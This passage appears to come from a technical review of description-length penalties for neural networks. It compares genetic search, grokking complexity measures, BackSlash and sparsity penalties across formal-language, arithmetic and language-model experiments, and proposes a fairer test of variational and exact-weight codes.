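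The genetic search sometimes failed. With only 100 training strings, the evolved network for matched brackets did worse than the best standard one, at 1.107 bits per symbol compared with 0.945. On aⁿbⁿcⁿ, the network evolved on 500 strings would have given the 100-string training set a shorter code than the network evolved on that set did. For strings with two kinds of brackets, where a network has to remember the order in which they opened, the best evolved network had a total code of 148,497 bits, while one built by hand had 147,804. Genetic search can therefore miss shorter codes, as gradient descent did in Shaw and colleagues' parity experiment.

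These results are strong evidence that the whole method works on such tasks, but weaker evidence that the penalty itself helps, because the standard networks also used a different search method and a fixed architecture.

### Genetic search from a perfect network

In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues ran the same genetic search with each penalty. Each task had a reference network that gives every next symbol its exact probability under the grammar that generated the strings. Three of the six networks came from Lan and colleagues, a genetic search with the description-length penalty found another, and the team built the other two by hand. Each search started with a copy of the reference network in its population, so the experiment tests whether each objective keeps a perfect network, not whether the search could have found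 one.

The table shows how far each final network's test loss was above the theoretical optimum. The arithmetic task covers the syntax of nested sums, and the English task uses a tiny grammar with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep".

| Task | Reference network (bits) | Network kept by code length (bits) | Test gap, code length | Test gap, L1 | Test gap, L2 | Test gap, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
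| aⁿbⁿ | 139 | 139 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 241 | 241 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| One kind of bracket | 113 | 113 | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Two kinds of bracket | 579 | 327 | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Arithmetic | 967 | 431 | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| Toy English | 870 | 414 | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

The description-length penalty had the smallest gap on every task. With L1, L2 or no penalty, the search replaced the perfect network with one that fitted the training strings up to 6% better but fitted new strings worse.

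Abudy and colleagues argue that training with a good objective should replace a perfect network only with one at least as good, and that only description length met this standard. Their results include two exceptions. On the task with two kinds of brackets, the perfect network and its labels take 2,701 bits, while its replacement takes 2,457 and predicts 2% worse. On toy English, the replacement saved 457 bits but gave zero probability to a symbol that can occur. Its test loss was infinite until the team added a tiny probability to every zero.

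Part of the problem is that the reference network for two kinds of brackets was longer than it needed to be. When the search could change only weights and biases, it shortened that network to 490 bits without making it worse. But the imperfect network still had the shorter total code, because its description was 163 bits shorter and it needed only 9 more bits to encode the 500 training strings. At that rate, the perfect network would need over 9,000 strings to have the shorter total code. This fits the earlier experiment with 20,000 strings, where the hand-built network had the shorter code.

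The comparison with L1 and L2 may also be too favourable to description length. Abudy and colleagues used a coefficient of 1 for both penalties in gradient descent and don't report tuning it for the genetic search. If they used 1 there too, the perfect aⁿbⁿ network had an L2 penalty of only 15, compared with 139 bits under the fraction code. A stronger L2 penalty might have prevented some of the overfitting. They also used only one random seed.

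Much of the benefit on the simplest tasks came from limiting the architecture. When the search could change only the weights and biases, networks trained with any of the penalties came within 0.2% of the optimum on aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ. The penalties still differed widely on harder tasks such as toy English, where the gap from the optimum was 0.8% with the description-length penalty, 12.7% with L1 and 39.3% with L2.

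### Gradient descent from a perfect network

Abudy and colleagues also trained reference networks by gradient descent, but only with L1, L2 or no penalty, so this experiment shows how standard penalties behave but doesn't test description length as an objective.

| Task | Test gap at the start | After training, no penalty | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
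| One kind of bracket | 0.8% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 4.4% |

Both penalties did more harm than having no penalty at all, probably because they keep shrinking large weights that the network needs.

The fraction code also counts every digit of a weight, whether or not it affects the predictions. Training without a penalty lengthened the code for the aⁿbⁿ weights from 274 to 5,524 bits, although the network predicted almost as well as before. Even a tiny training step can turn a weight of 1 into a fraction with a long numerator and denominator. The length of a variational code would hardly change, because with noise in the weights, unimportant digits need not be encoded.

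The fraction code is also impractical for large networks. Every non-zero weight takes at least 7 bits, so a million of them take at least 7 million bits, about 42 times the length of CIFAR-10's raw-label code. The code doesn't exploit repetition, so a million weights that all equal 0.7 take 17 million bits, whereas a learned mixture prior can describe them in very few bits.

### Complexity during grokking

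Rounding the weights before compressing them is one way to avoid counting useless digits. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* for small transformers that learn arithmetic modulo 113, where numbers wrap around after 112. Networks can memorise the training examples in such tasks quickly, then suddenly start to get new ones right much later, which is called grokking.

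To measure a network's complexity, DeMoss and colleagues round its weights, replace each weight matrix with one that needs fewer numbers, and compress the result with an ordinary file compressor. They search for the smallest file that keeps the training loss within a set distance of the original network's. The files are 30 to 40 times smaller than those from simpler methods.

Complexity rose as regularised networks memorised the training examples and fell as they learned to generalise. Without regularisation, complexity stayed high and the networks never generalised. This pattern depends partly on the compressor. When the compressor used only rounding, networks trained with weight decay did not show the rise and fall on addition or subtraction.

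The file size is not differentiable, so their training penalty uses spectral entropy instead. Any matrix has a list of singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions. If pᵢ is the i-th singular value divided by their sum, the spectral entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

and e^H is the effective number of directions the matrix uses. A matrix with 128 equal singular values has an effective number of 128, and one with a single non-zero value has 1. A 128 × 512 matrix contains 65,536 numbers, but one that uses only ten directions can be stored in about 6,400. Unlike L2 or a Gaussian KL term, spectral entropy doesn't change when all the weights in a matrix double.

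DeMoss and colleagues combined this penalty with weight decay and fixed Gaussian noise in the weights, a technique they trace to Hinton and van Camp. The combination gave the most compressible networks and the shortest total descriptions. But networks trained with weight decay alone also generalised, so the new penalty was not necessary for generalisation. The experiment also doesn't separate the penalty's effect from the noise's. Even the best networks were too complex to give a useful bound on test error, which is unsurprising because the training labels for addition take only about 17 kbits.

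A fall in complexity can accompany generalisation without causing it. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) tested this by controlling the size of the weights, and concluded that the fall in spectral entropy, rather than growth in the weights, most directly determines how long grokking takes. That supports penalising spectral entropy rather than weight size, but a penalty that speeds up grokking doesn't necessarily improve the final network.

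### Penalties on larger networks

*BackSlash* (Wu, Wen and Han, 2025) applied a differentiable penalty to language models with up to 7 billion weights. The penalty is the average of |w|^ν over all the weights, and training keeps re-estimating ν from their current distribution. Setting ν to 1 gives L1, and 2 gives L2. The penalty comes from the code length of a rounded weight under a bell-shaped prior with an adjustable peak and tails, but it omits the terms for the prior's width and normalisation, so it is only part of a true code length. Wu and colleagues chose its coefficient by trial and error.

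They trained four models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then rounded and encoded the weights.

| Model | Bits per weight, ordinary | Bits per weight, penalised | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7.31 | 2.64 | 93.6% | 92.6% |
| GPT-2 | 7.78 | 2.46 | 85.9% | 88.7% |
| Llama 3 | 5.49 | 1.72 | 86.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemma 2 | 4.45 | 1.16 | 87.0% | 85.9% |

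The penalty reliably shortened the description of the weights, but across these models and four other tasks, accuracy rose twice, fell five times and stayed the same once. Some of the changes were tiny. Wu and colleagues attribute the two gains to regularisation, which is plausible, but without repeated runs the gains are hard to distinguish from chance.

None of these models gives a short code for its labels. Even BERT, the smallest, takes about 290 million bits, while each review's label takes only one. The penalty used here pulls the weights towards zero. If the receiver already had a pretrained model, a more suitable penalty would measure how far training moves the weights from their pretrained values.

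Barth and von Petersenn (2025), in *Efficient compression of neural networks and datasets*, instead penalise the number of non-zero weights. They argue that any prior over the weights must itself be described using another prior, and so on until only a uniform code remains, whose length is proportional to the number of weights. However, a million weights can share one prior that takes few bits to describe, so counting weights may greatly overestimate the description length needed.

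The number of nonzero weights is not differentiable, so one method replaces it with the sum of 1 − e^(−β|w|). With β = 5, a weight of 0.01 contributes 0.05, a weight of 1 contributes 0.99, and a weight of 10 contributes 1. The penalty therefore barely pulls large weights towards zero, whereas L1 and L2 keep shrinking them.

Barth and von Petersenn tested the penalty by training a large network on data generated by a smaller, sparse one. When the source network was simple, penalised networks generalised better and needed fewer examples. On real images and text, they report much smaller networks with minimal loss of accuracy. As with formal languages, the clearest gains in prediction came where the researchers knew a simple solution existed.

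### What a fair comparison would need

These successes don't show that exact weights make a better penalty than noisy ones. In the parity experiment, Shaw and colleagues' variational code also strongly favoured a hand-built network over the trained ones. Both kinds of code can favour a short exact solution when researchers supply it. The non-variational studies with the best results also used genetic search, which suits only tiny networks. Each of Abudy and colleagues' runs used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours.

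A fair test of variational and non-variational penalties would use the same architecture, data, starting networks, search method and computing budget for both. Both codes would also use the same prior, such as a learned mixture, and treat the architecture in the same way, so they would differ only in whether they describe exact weights or distributions over weights. Genetic search could minimise both code lengths for small networks, because it needs only a score for each candidate. For the variational code, it would alter each weight's noise level as well as its mean.

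The test should start from random networks as well as perfect ones, use several seeds, and include L1 and L2 penalties with tuned coefficients. It also needs a task with no known short solution, such as classifying a few thousand photographs. If the exact-weight code led to better predictions under these conditions, the problem would be the variational form. If training with both codes preserved a perfect network but never found one from a random start, the problem would be the search. No published study seems to have made this comparison.
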